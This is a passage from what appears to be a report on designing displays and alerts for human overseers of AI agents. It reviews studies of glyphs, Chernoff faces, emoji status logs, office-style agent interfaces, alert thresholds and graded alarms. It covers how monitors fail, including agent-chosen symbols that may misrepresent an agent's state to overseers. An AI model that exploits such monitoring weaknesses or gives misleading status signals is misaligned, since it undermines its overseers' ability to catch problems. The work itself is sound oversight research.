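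The error score was roughly the number of better matches that people overlooked for each choice. With 16 patients, it was 2.5 for filled stars, 2.6 for spokes and 4.0 for parallel coordinates. With 36 patients, the scores rose to 5.0, 6.2 and 10.8 respectively. The two kinds of star did not differ significantly, but both had lower error scores than parallel coordinates.

The error for filled stars doubled when the set grew from 16 patients to 36, but a larger set contains more wrong answers. Someone choosing at random would have an average error of 6 with 16 patients and 16 with 36. Compared with guessing, people did slightly better with the larger set. This suggests stars are a reasonable way to search a few dozen agents, although the search was slow, at about 50 seconds per trial. If developers can already calculate how similar two runs are, a sorted list would be faster.

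Filling a star also draws attention to its area, which can mislead. With four spokes of lengths r₁ to r₄, in order around the centre, the area is:

½ (r₁ + r₃)(r₂ + r₄)

If all four measures are at their normal level of 1, the star's area is 2. If all of them double, the area is 8, so a twofold change looks like a fourfold one. The area also depends on the order of the spokes. When two measures double, the area is 4.5 if their spokes are next to each other and 4 if they are opposite. If two measures are at 1 and the other two are at 0, the star is a triangle when the nonzero spokes are neighbours and a line with no area when they are opposite. A designer should keep the same order for every agent and avoid treating the size of the shape as an overall risk score.

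### Chernoff faces

In 1973 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each item in a data set as a cartoon face. His faces had up to 18 adjustable features, including the length of the nose, the size of the eyes and the curve of the mouth. To show 12 measures, a designer assigns each one to a feature and holds the other six constant. Chernoff tried the faces on two tasks. The first was to group similar items. The second, which is close to monitoring, was to find where the character of the faces changed in a series from successive moments.

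He reasoned that people recognise faces easily and notice small changes in them. If this ability extends to cartoon faces, an overseer could see at a glance which of 50 agents on a screen had changed.

#### Are faces read at a glance?

In *An Experimental Analysis of the Effectiveness of Features in Chernoff Faces*, Morris, Ebert and Rheingans tested this idea with 24 people. Each person looked for a target among 5, 10, 25 or 50 faces and reported whether it was there. The target was a face with small eyes, a face with eyebrows slanting inward, a face with both, or one specific face. Most other features varied at random. The faces stayed on the screen for 0.4 or 2 seconds.

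After 0.4 seconds, people did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was mostly between 45% and 55%, and the number of faces made no significant difference. After 2 seconds, people did significantly better than chance, and better with fewer faces. The paper's statistical tables imply that they answered 263 of the 384 longer trials correctly, or 68%. The combination of small eyes and slanted brows seems to have been the easiest target. The specific face was harder, and many participants said they had to check several features before deciding.

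Psychologists call visual processing pre-attentive when it happens automatically across the whole field of view. For example, a red dot is about as easy to find among 50 grey dots as among 5. The results suggest that people checked the faces one after another. If they had processed facial features pre-attentively, 0.4 seconds should have been enough and extra faces should have made little difference. The eyes move to a new point about three times a second, so a viewer gets one or two looks in 0.4 seconds and about six in 2 seconds, which may be enough to cover 5 faces but not 50.

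The experiment is small, with one trial per person for each combination of target, number of faces and viewing time. It also tested how people search a crowd of faces, so they may still read the expression of a single face very quickly. But an overseer with many agents has to search a crowd, and other studies support the result. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*, by Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, covers 64 studies. Seven of them varied the number of glyphs on the screen, and performance fell in all seven as the number rose. Four of those seven used faces.

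#### Faces compared with other glyphs

Studies have had mixed results on whether faces work better than other glyphs. Fuchs and colleagues found seven comparisons of faces with circular glyphs such as stars and polygons. Faces did better in four and worse in three.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared faces with different glyphs. In tasks that involved grouping or searching whole glyphs, people did better with faces than with polygons without spokes in three studies, but worse with faces than with spoked designs in two. Results also depend on the task. When MacGregor and Slovic (1986) had people read marathon runners' completion times from glyphs, people did best with faces, followed by bars and then stars. When Casey (1987) asked people to detect when one measure of an item had changed markedly compared with the others, they did better with both bars and polygons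 than with faces. Casey's task is closer to an overseer's job than MacGregor and Slovic's.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Chernoff Faces, Star Glyphs, and Spatial Visualisations* (Lee, Reilly and Butavicius, 2003) reports one of the three experiments in which faces did worse than an alternative. People answered questions about data in which every measure had only two possible values. With both faces and stars, they answered slowly, inaccurately and with low confidence. They were faster and more confident with maps that placed similar items close together, but they were accurate with only one of the two methods for calculating similarity. With the other, they were confident in inaccurate answers. This is worse for oversight than low confidence, because an unsure overseer is more likely to check.

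Jacob, Egeth and Bevan (1976) found that people sorted items into groups better when the data were shown as Chernoff faces than as numbers or polygons. De Soete and De Corte cite this result in *On the Perceptual Salience of Features of Chernoff Faces* and add that faces can help people remember the main conclusions, especially when a feature matches the meaning of its measure, though they did not test memory themselves. A team that reviews incidents might benefit from this, because a face with a huge nose could be easier to remember than a row of values.

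A more recent experiment supports faces for one kind of task. Colasanti, Borgo and Jones (2019), in *Emoji and Chernoff*, compared Chernoff faces, stars and emoji. The emoji were yellow cartoon faces in which the depth of the smile, the size of each eye and the width of each eyebrow showed five measures. Eighteen people did three tasks with the following average accuracy:

| Task | Chernoff face | Emoji | Star |
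|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the glyph with the higher overall value | 81% | 91% | 95% |
| Find a target glyph among 25 or 36 | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Find a given row of three glyphs among 36 | 95% | 92% | 84% |

People found the target significantly faster with stars than with either kind of face. On the last task, they were significantly more accurate with Chernoff faces than with stars, while the difference between emoji and stars could have been due to chance. Three faces in a row may have been easier to remember than three irregular polygons. Faces might therefore help an analyst look for a known sequence of agent states in a long record, but the second task is closer to picking out one failing agent.

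### Assigning measures to facial features

The spokes of a star look much alike, so which measure goes on which spoke matters little, except that it affects the star's area. The choice matters more for a face, because its features are far less interchangeable. Four measures can be assigned to 18 features in 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 73,440 ways. For each measure, the designer also chooses whether a high value makes the feature larger or smaller, which brings the total to almost 1.2 million.

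Suppose a designer wants to show four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, for two agents. Agent A finishes many tasks at low cost and with few errors, but scores 0.9 on a deception probe. Agent B is slow and expensive and makes many errors, but scores 0.1 on the probe. In both versions of the display, a higher value gives a broader smile, more sharply slanted brows, larger eyes or a longer face.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Feature in version 1 | Feature in version 2 |
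|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 0.9 | 0.1 | Smile | Face length |
| Tool errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | Brow slant | Smile |
| Deception probe | 0.9 | 0.1 | Eye size | Brow slant |
| Cost | 0.1 | 0.9 | Face length | Eye size |

In version 1, agent A looks cheerful, with a broad smile, relaxed brows and large eyes, while agent B looks angry, with a frown, slanted brows and small eyes. In version 2, the two agents swap faces. Agent B now has the broad smile because nine tenths of the error scale counts as a smile.

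Both versions show the same numbers and follow the same simple rule. But an overseer using version 1 would probably look at agent B first, and could easily mistake agent A's wide eyes, which represent its deception score, for a sign of friendliness. This is an anthropomorphic misreading, which means taking a human-like cue in a display as evidence of a human-like state that the data do not establish. Version 2 happens to draw attention to the agent with the high probe score, but it also makes that agent look hostile, and the probe did not measure hostility.

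#### Measured effects of the assignment

De Soete and De Corte measured how strongly each feature of a Chernoff face affects what people see. They asked 23 students to rate the similarity of pairs of faces from 1 to 9. One face was the same in every pair, and the other differed from it in a planned combination of 15 features. The curve of the mouth affected the ratings most. The height of the face and the lengths of the eyes and eyebrows also had a clear effect. The slant of the eyes, the distance between them and the height of the eyebrows had no significant effect.

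An overseer could therefore miss a large change in an agent's error rate if it appeared only in the slant of the eyes. De Soete and De Corte recommend using the mouth to show the most important measure. They also warn that an extreme value for one feature can hide the effect of another. They cite Chernoff and Rizvi (1975), who showed that changing which measure is assigned to which feature may change the conclusions people reach when they compare faces.

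The choice of feature also affects accuracy. In the study by Colasanti and colleagues, participants chose the glyph with the higher value from pairs that differed in only one measure. Average accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across the features of Chernoff faces, but only from 89% to 93% for emoji and from 91% to 97% for stars. Choosing the wrong facial feature would reduce accuracy more than choosing the wrong type of glyph.

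The researchers tried to even out response times across the emoji's features by enlarging the ones people had responded to slowly. Participants then answered faster with the emoji, but they also answered faster with the stars and Chernoff faces, which had not changed, so practice probably explains part of the gain. Accuracy with the emoji rose from 91% to 93%, which could easily be chance.

#### Emotional meaning

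A smile keeps its emotional meaning even when the sizes of the features are evened out. When an expression fits the data, viewers can read the face without a key. Jacob (1978) turned data about psychiatric patients into faces whose expressions resembled those of people with conditions such as depression and paranoia. According to Fuchs and colleagues, participants could match the faces to the conditions without training or knowledge of how the data controlled the features.

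Jacob's data described people whose conditions can show in their faces, but an AI agent's cost and error rate have no natural expression. Viewers who read the face without a key will therefore see meanings the designer did not intend. Making every bad value look angry would prevent the reversal in the example, but an agent that had only run over budget would then look as malicious as one that had lied.

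Pictures that match the subject can work better than faces. In an experiment by Siirtola (2005), people answered questions about cars more accurately with car-shaped glyphs than with faces. On the car glyphs, a larger hood meant a more powerful engine. An agent display could similarly show cost as a stack of coins or remaining time as a clock. Such pictures suggest which measure they represent and, unlike faces, don't imply a mood.

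### Emoji status logs

In the experiment by Colasanti and colleagues, software calculated the curve of each emoji's smile from the data, so the emoji were charts. But in the emoji logs of the "visual cortex in the loop" proposal, the monitored model chooses the symbols, so they are no more reliable than its other output.

Symbols for activities, such as the magnifying glass, are safer than faces because an overseer can check them against the log. A face makes a claim that is much harder to check. If an agent prints a worried face after a failed test, the symbol may simply be what usually follows a failure in the text it learned from. It doesn't establish that the agent is worried, or that it will be more careful. Nor does a calm face establish that the work is going well. (Reasoning text has the same weakness, and a later section deals with it.)

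Developers could avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software choose the symbols. The display could show a magnifying glass when the log records a call to a search tool, and a bin when it records a deleted file. The agent would then have no direct control over the symbols. This works for actions but not for states such as uncertainty, which leave no direct record in the log.

A display could also show the model's own symbols next to the calculated ones. A mismatch would give the overseer a reason to look more closely. Software can count mismatches for every agent, so nobody needs to watch for them.

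Even accurate symbols become hard to search in large numbers. If an agent makes 400 tool calls, the display shows 400 symbols, and a single warning sign is easy to miss if the rest are just as colourful. Important events would stand out if the display showed routine actions as small grey marks and used colour only for those few events. A row of symbols also hides how long each step took unless the display spaces them by time.

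### Agents as office workers

Some tools for managing agents draw them as people. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent as a worker at a desk in an office drawn in the style of an old video game. The user starts a task by choosing an empty desk and typing a prompt. When an agent hands part of its work to helper agents, the helpers appear as smaller characters next to the desk. Clicking on an agent opens its record, including a feed of its actions, a timeline, its files and a technical log. Another tool from 2026, Munder Difflin, shows coding agents as characters in an office.

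Zhao and colleagues compared their interface, AgentGUI, with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source program for running agents. Eight people used one interface for each of two agents and answered questions about what the agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the standard dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80%, although one very low score with the standard dashboard accounts for part of that gap. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

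These results support the interface as a whole, but they can't show whether the characters helped, because the two interfaces also differed in how they arranged and separated the records. Participants gained most on questions about time and output files, for which AgentGUI has a timeline and one-click previews. They would probably have done about as well with plain rectangles in place of the characters. Participants also answered specific questions and were told where to find the relevant information, whereas an overseer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

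Characters have some practical uses, though labelled boxes in fixed positions could serve the same purposes. A fixed desk makes each agent easier to find again, grouped desks show which agents work together, and small figures show which agent started which helpers.

However, showing agents as office workers can lead overseers to assume that they behave like people. A worker who is typing seems to be making progress, but an agent stuck in a loop also produces a steady stream of actions. A worker sitting still seems idle, but the agent may be waiting for a large job that it started elsewhere. People also expect colleagues to ask when they are unsure and to remember yesterday's instructions, and an agent may do neither. An overseer who expects the same of an agent might check it less often.

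#### Liking, trust and error detection

Whether people like human-like looks is a separate question from whether those looks have this effect. In the study by Colasanti and colleagues, nine of the 18 participants named emoji as a good choice for finding a row of three glyphs and only one named Chernoff faces, although average accuracy was slightly higher with Chernoff faces (95%) than with emoji (92%). Fuchs and colleagues list four studies in which people did not always perform best with the glyphs they preferred. Preference is sometimes a good guide, though. In the study by Mantovani and colleagues, most of the participants who complained about parallel coordinates were right to do so.

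Neither Colasanti and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured trust. A test of how the human-like look affects oversight would need two versions of the same display, one with characters and one with plain labelled boxes, with identical records behind both. Some agents would make mistakes that the display did not mark. The human-like look would harm oversight if overseers opened the records less often and missed more mistakes with the characters, even if they enjoyed using that version. It would help if they opened the records more often because the office was pleasant to use.

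Until such results exist, a cautious design would use a character only to identify an agent, and would keep the character's expression and posture the same whatever the agent does. Small bars next to the character, all starting from the same baseline, can show the measures.

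## Setting alert thresholds and levels

Charts and symbols leave the overseer to decide which score is high enough to act on. With an alert, the designer makes that decision in advance by choosing a threshold, and the software flags every run that scores above it. The scores of harmless runs and real problems overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but also flags more harmless runs.

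### The price of catching more problems

The monitor in the earlier example covers 10,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are real problems. Its threshold gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Here is how it compares with a lower and a higher threshold at about the same sensitivity (a d′ of 3.5 to 3.6):

| Threshold | Problems flagged | Problems missed | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
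|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |
| High | 6 | 4 | about 5 | 55% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches three more problems and adds about 95 false alarms. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the extra alerts take about 16 hours a day, or more than five hours for each extra problem. Moving to the low threshold takes another 150 hours and catches about one more problem.

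Five hours of checking is a short time to spend if the problem is an agent deleting customer records, but a long time if it is a badly formatted report. An alert is worth checking when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that a check would prevent, outweighs the time the check takes. Designers should apply this test to only the alerts that a lower threshold would add, because the average over all alerts overstates the value of checking the added ones.

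This calculation assumes that the overseer checks every alert. Engineers in safety-critical industries usually set thresholds low to miss as little as possible, but the resulting false alarms change how people respond to alerts.

### Responses to alerts and to silence

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting on an alert, and reliance, which means leaving things alone while the monitor is silent. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after many false alarms, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding.

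*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured how compliance with alarms depends on their positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. While doing arithmetic to order supplies, they decided whether to rework each container of finished product, using only an alarm system that marked it as good or faulty. The system's hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same for everyone, but the experimenters varied how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. By the second block of 100 containers, students acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on almost all of them when 70% or 90% were.

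In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least 90% of them. Another 16 acted on some and ignored others, which was usually a worse strategy. If 30% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who acts on a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time. Ignoring the alarms made sense in this experiment because students lost the same number of points for ignoring a true alarm as for acting on a false one. An overseer has good reason to keep checking alarms if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

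Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route air traffic control centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. Yet Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts, 47% of them false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. The comparison covers only five facilities, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

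False alarms seem to matter more in a medical study of AI. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,047 patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. On some doctors' screens, one of two AI aids marked suspected growths. Both aids had detected every growth in separate tests, but one had a false-positive rate of 3.2% and the other 0.6%. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 44.3% of patients without an aid, 43.4% with the aid with more false alarms and 50.4% with the other. They also removed harmless tissue more often when using the aid with more false alarms.

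These doctors could see the camera image, just as controllers can see the radar, so access to the evidence does not always protect people from the effects of false alarms. But the aids also differed in how long their false marks stayed on the screen, which may explain part of the result.

#### When silence seems safe

People rely more on the absence of an alert when that absence is more often correct. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, every student left the unmarked containers alone when at least 86% of them were good. In the second, 80 other students could inspect the data behind any container. They checked almost none of the unmarked containers when 98% of them were good, but about 40% when 93% were good. A later group, who had an extra task, checked only about 9% at that same 93%.

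In the agent example, 99.99% of unflagged runs have no problem, so overseers have little reason to open them. Random spot checks would barely help, because someone who reviewed 100 of the 9,891 unflagged runs each day would find a missed problem about once every 99 days.

People may also welcome a display that hides unflagged cases. In one version of Zhou's baggage experiment, the software hid every image it judged safe. Students whose system was right 90% of the time gave this version their highest trust ratings, although it would hide 3 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. Most differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

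#### Leaning towards false alarms or misses

An alert threshold whose errors are mostly false alarms may still be better than one that produces more misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. Twelve pilots used an alert that made about 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

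The pilots with the lower threshold were far better at telling conflicts from safe passes, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. They also steered about 11% more accurately, probably because they needed to watch the traffic less while the alert was silent. In some conditions they responded about a second more slowly, which suggests a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the increase in d′, and they warned against extending the result to much lower thresholds because about 70% of the alerts in the second group were true. Only 8% of the agent monitor's alerts are true, which is far below that level.

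### Splitting the alerts into two levels

A graded alert keeps the low threshold and adds a stricter one above it. If the strict threshold in the agent example catches 6 of the 10 problems at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the 10,000 runs divide as follows:

| Level | Runs | Real problems | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | about 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Lower | about 98 | 3 | 3% |
| No alert | about 9,891 | 1 | 0.01% |

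If the overseer has time to check 30 alerts a day and there is only one level, 30 alerts picked at random from the 109 would contain about 2.5 real problems. With two levels, the overseer can check all 11 alerts in the top level and 19 from the lower one, and find about 6.6. The monitor is no more accurate, and checking alerts in order of score would find at least as many problems. Levels are useful because a team can set a different rule for each, such as pausing the agent at the top level and reviewing lower-level alerts by the end of the day.

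The main risk is that overseers stop opening the lower level once they learn that 97 of every 100 alerts in it are false. They would then miss the three real problems there. A team with time to check all 109 alerts would find nine problems with either design, so the split could only harm that team. Overseers might also stop every agent in the top level without checking, which would halt about five harmless runs a day.

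### Evidence that graded alerts help

*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested the conditions closest to those in the agent example. Thirty students did flight-like tasks while an alarm system monitored two engines for faults. The chance of a fault in any given second was 1%. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true. To check an alarm, students turned to a second screen and called up the engine readings.

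Each student used both a single-level alarm system and a two-level one. The two-level system split the same 100 alarms into 16 high-level alarms, 88% of them true, and 84 low-level alarms, 5% of them true. With the single-level system, students checked 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, so they were choosing almost at random. With the two-level system, they checked 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones.

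If the students checked nearly every high-level alarm, these averages imply that they checked only about a quarter of the low-level ones. Overseers who did the same in the agent example would find the six problems in the top level and probably one of the three in the lower level. But the students knew the predictive value of each level and worked for only two half-hour sessions, whereas overseers may see thousands of false alerts over several months.

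#### An experiment with up to three alert levels

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether additional levels help further. They randomly assigned 44 students to systems with one, two or three alert levels. (The researchers also count the green "ok" light, so they call these two-, three- and four-stage systems.)

The students did sums to order chemicals while about six containers a minute passed an automatic quality check. When the system flagged a container, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it and could not inspect it themselves. They lost points for each needless repair and each fault they let through. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged 68 of 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After a practice block with feedback, the experimenters told the students the true predictive values.

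| System | Colour | Alerts | Share that are real | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with a single alert level ignored 30 of the 68 alarms, which is a clear cry-wolf effect. Students with graded alerts responded to every red alert and ignored most or nearly all of the yellow ones. The groups did not differ significantly in total repairs, so graded alerts mainly changed which containers people repaired.

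Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. The repair counts work out to about 22 needless repairs with one level, 10 with two and 9 with three, if students chose at random among alerts of the same colour.

The number of misses did not differ significantly between the groups. The same calculation suggests that students ignored about 13, 12 and 9 of the flagged faults, so three levels may have helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show it. Misses are usually the more serious error for an overseer. On this evidence, a graded alert would save time and interrupt fewer harmless agents, but a team could not rely on it to reduce misses.

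#### More levels or a stricter threshold?

Students with three levels treated most yellow alerts like a green light. In effect, they used the system as a single alarm with a stricter threshold, and that threshold might explain the improvement.

In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) repeated the comparison with 60 students and added a strict single alarm, which sounded only for the cases that would have been amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were true. Only the three-level system and the strict alarm significantly improved the joint d′ of person and machine over the lenient single alarm. The strict alarm gave the highest d′ and the fewest misses of all four systems.

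The strict alarm was designed to miss more faults than the lenient one, but it led to fewer misses overall because people acted on all of its alarms. It flags about 23 of the 30 faults. The lenient alarm flags about 29, but someone who acts on 38 of its 68 alarms, as students did in the earlier experiment, repairs only about 16 faults. Among students given three alert levels, 10 of 14 ignored nearly all of the lowest-level alerts, and half treated the middle level like the top one.

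In the agent example, a strict alarm alone would flag 6 problems and the lenient one flags 9, so the strict alarm would be better only if overseers ignored more than a third of the lenient alarm's alerts at random. They may be less likely to do so than these students, because they can open an agent's record before deciding. If they do open it, a lower alert level is worth keeping.

Alert systems may gain little from having more than three levels. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared systems with two, three and four alert levels in a study of 48 people. Participants made more correct decisions with three or four levels than with two, but the difference between three and four was not significant.

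### Experiments in which graded alerts did not help

The pilots in the study by Wickens and Colcombe also used a graded alert in some sessions. For a predicted conflict, the display border turned red or a voice said "conflict". For a close call, the border turned amber or the voice said "traffic". The close-call level did not improve the pilots' responses to conflicts overall in either experiment. In the experiment with the higher threshold, it made their steering slightly worse, especially when the alerts were visual.

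The alert levels in this study differed much less in accuracy than those in the studies where graded alerts helped. In the experiment with the lower threshold, about 71% of top-level alerts and 50% of middle-level alerts were true, so pilots had good reason to check both. The figures were 88% and 29% in Wiczorek and colleagues' study, and 88% and 5% in Bustamante and Bliss's. The pilots could also see the traffic for themselves, which made the alert's estimate less useful. Each experiment in this study had only 12 pilots, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. The agent example, with levels of 55% and 3%, is more like the studies where graded alerts helped.

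Zhou's results are less favourable to graded alerts. Eighteen students screened X-rays with both a two-way alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a graded one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The type of alarm made no significant difference when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time, but at 90%, students did significantly worse with the graded alarm. Their d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone, so they would have done better by following its advice every time.

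Zhou suggests that with such an accurate system, the intermediate messages made students doubt it without giving them much more information. About 16 of every 100 images carried one of these messages, so students who overruled the system on those images had many chances to be wrong. The result could also be due to chance, since each level of accuracy had only six students.

People can also perform worse than a good aid when it gives only yes-or-no advice. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students judge from the lengths of bars whether products were faulty. Without help, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8. With an aid whose own d′ was 2.6, they gave its advice too little weight and reached only 2.0, though telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised this to 2.5. With a poor aid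 (d′ of 1.05), they gave its advice too much weight and fell to 1.6, with or without feedback.

The results suggest that graded alerts help when the levels differ sharply in predictive value, and when people are too busy to check everything. They seem least useful when the person would do better by following the monitor. That situation may be rare in agent monitoring, because when eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong, someone has to check them. No study described here tested graded alerts with people overseeing AI agents.

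### Designing the alert

A reasonable starting point is two alert levels, each with its own response. A third level makes sense only if the team would respond to it differently. If nobody has time for the lower level, the team can send its alerts to an automated reviewer or check a random sample. Checking 20 of the level's 98 daily alerts would find only about four of its 21 real problems a week, but it would show whether the level's predictive value is changing. Leaving the lower level on the live screen for people to ignore is probably the worst option, because it trains them to dismiss alerts.

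The wording of each alert level should match its predictive value. Wiczorek and colleagues used "potentially too high", "probably too high" and "too high" for levels at which 18%, 50% and 88% of alerts were true. Bustamante and Bliss used "danger" for a level at which 88% of alerts were true. That word would be too strong for the agent monitor's top level, where almost half of the alerts are false. Labels that name the response, such as "review now" and "review today", avoid overstating how likely an alert is to be true.

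Colour should follow the familiar yellow-to-red order, with a word or shape beside it because some people in a workplace will have impaired colour vision. Manzey and colleagues excluded such people from their first two experiments. Sound is best kept for the top level. Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment detected conflicts more accurately with spoken alerts than with visual ones, but in the second, which had more alerts, speech seemed to disrupt steering slightly. In most of these studies, colour and wording changed along with the predictive value, so the effect of each cannot be separated.

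#### Printing the predictive value

In the main experiments where graded alerts helped, people knew how often alerts at each level were right. An overseer without this information has to learn it from experience, which is slow when real problems are rare. The display could show this accuracy as a count, such as "6 of the last 11 alerts at this level were real problems". A count also shows how little data the estimate is based on. With 6 out of 11, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 79%.

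The printed predictive value needs regular updating because it depends on the base rate. If real problems fall from 10 a day to 2, the top level's predictive value drops from 55% to about 19%, even if the monitor doesn't change. Printing "3%" beside the lower level is accurate but could encourage people to ignore those alerts. The team can counter this by stating the harm a missed problem would cause and how many of these alerts it expects each person to check. None of these experiments compared displays with and without the printed value, so a team would need to test its effect.

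#### Offering the evidence

Letting people check an alarm against the underlying data was the strongest remedy for the cry-wolf effect in these studies. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most alarms, and none ignored 90% or more. These students made the right decision on 98% of alarms.

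Checking alarms took time away from the students' other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. When the researchers lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, other students checked only slightly less often. A heavier workload had a larger effect. Students with a third task ignored most alarms when only 10% were true.

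These results carry over to agent monitoring only if checking an agent is also quick and conclusive. Reading a full trace can take many minutes and still leave the overseer unsure, so the alert should open at the action that triggered it, with the user's instruction and the affected file beside it. The team also has to limit how many alerts reach each person, since 98 ten-minute checks would take two people a full working day.

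## Keeping alerts manageable: lessons from control rooms

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have struggled with too many alarms for decades. They sit in a control room away from the equipment and, like overseers of AI agents, depend on screens to learn that something has gone wrong. Engineers in these industries have developed detailed rules for keeping alarms to a number that people can handle. Experiments support some of these rules, while others rest on expert judgement.

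### Two accidents

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid escaped and exploded. By then, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

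According to the regulator's 1997 accident report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers had set 87% of the plant's alarms to high priority, so the priorities hardly helped the operators decide what to deal with first. The operators also had no overview display of the process, which might have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

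Explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, in 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). They received 300 to 400 on a normal day and 8,500 during one incident. The same briefing gives industry averages of 900 to 2,000 a day, so the normal figure was not especially high. But the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits, according to *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015). When alarms sound during ordinary work, people learn to ignore them (the cry-wolf effect), even if the total number is manageable.

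### Deciding what deserves an alarm

In 1999 a British industry association published the guide to alarm systems now known as EEMUA 191. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 contain similar rules. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines definitions and targets from all three.

In this system, an alarm signals a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started normally is not an alarm and belongs in a log. HSE adds that every alarm needs a defined response and operators must have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

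To apply these rules, a team that includes operators reviews each alarm. For each one, the team works out:

- what could cause it
- what would happen if nobody acted
- what the operator should do
- how much time the operator has

If there is nothing for the operator to do, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. If the response is always the same, software can often carry it out. The team then sets a priority based on the consequences and the time available. About 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. In the industries covered by the Energy Institute, the actual split was 25% low, 40% medium and 35% high.

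A few problem alarms usually cause much of the load. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%. Permanently active alarms fell from 30 to eight, but the average alarm rate fell by only 26%, from ten every ten minutes to about seven.

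Engineers say an alarm chatters when it switches on and off rapidly, often because a measurement hovers around the threshold. They fix this with a short delay or a deadband, which is a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that ends it. The same fix would work for a probe score. If an alert starts at 0.80 and ends only below 0.70, a score that fluctuates between 0.79 and 0.81 causes one alert instead of dozens.

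Operators can also shelve a troublesome alarm, which hides it for a limited time. *YA 711 principles for alarm systems design* describes shelving as a last resort for irrelevant alarms that filtering and suppression have missed.

Finally, the plant tracks its alarm rates. An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These are some of the targets listed by the IChemE Safety Centre:

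| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

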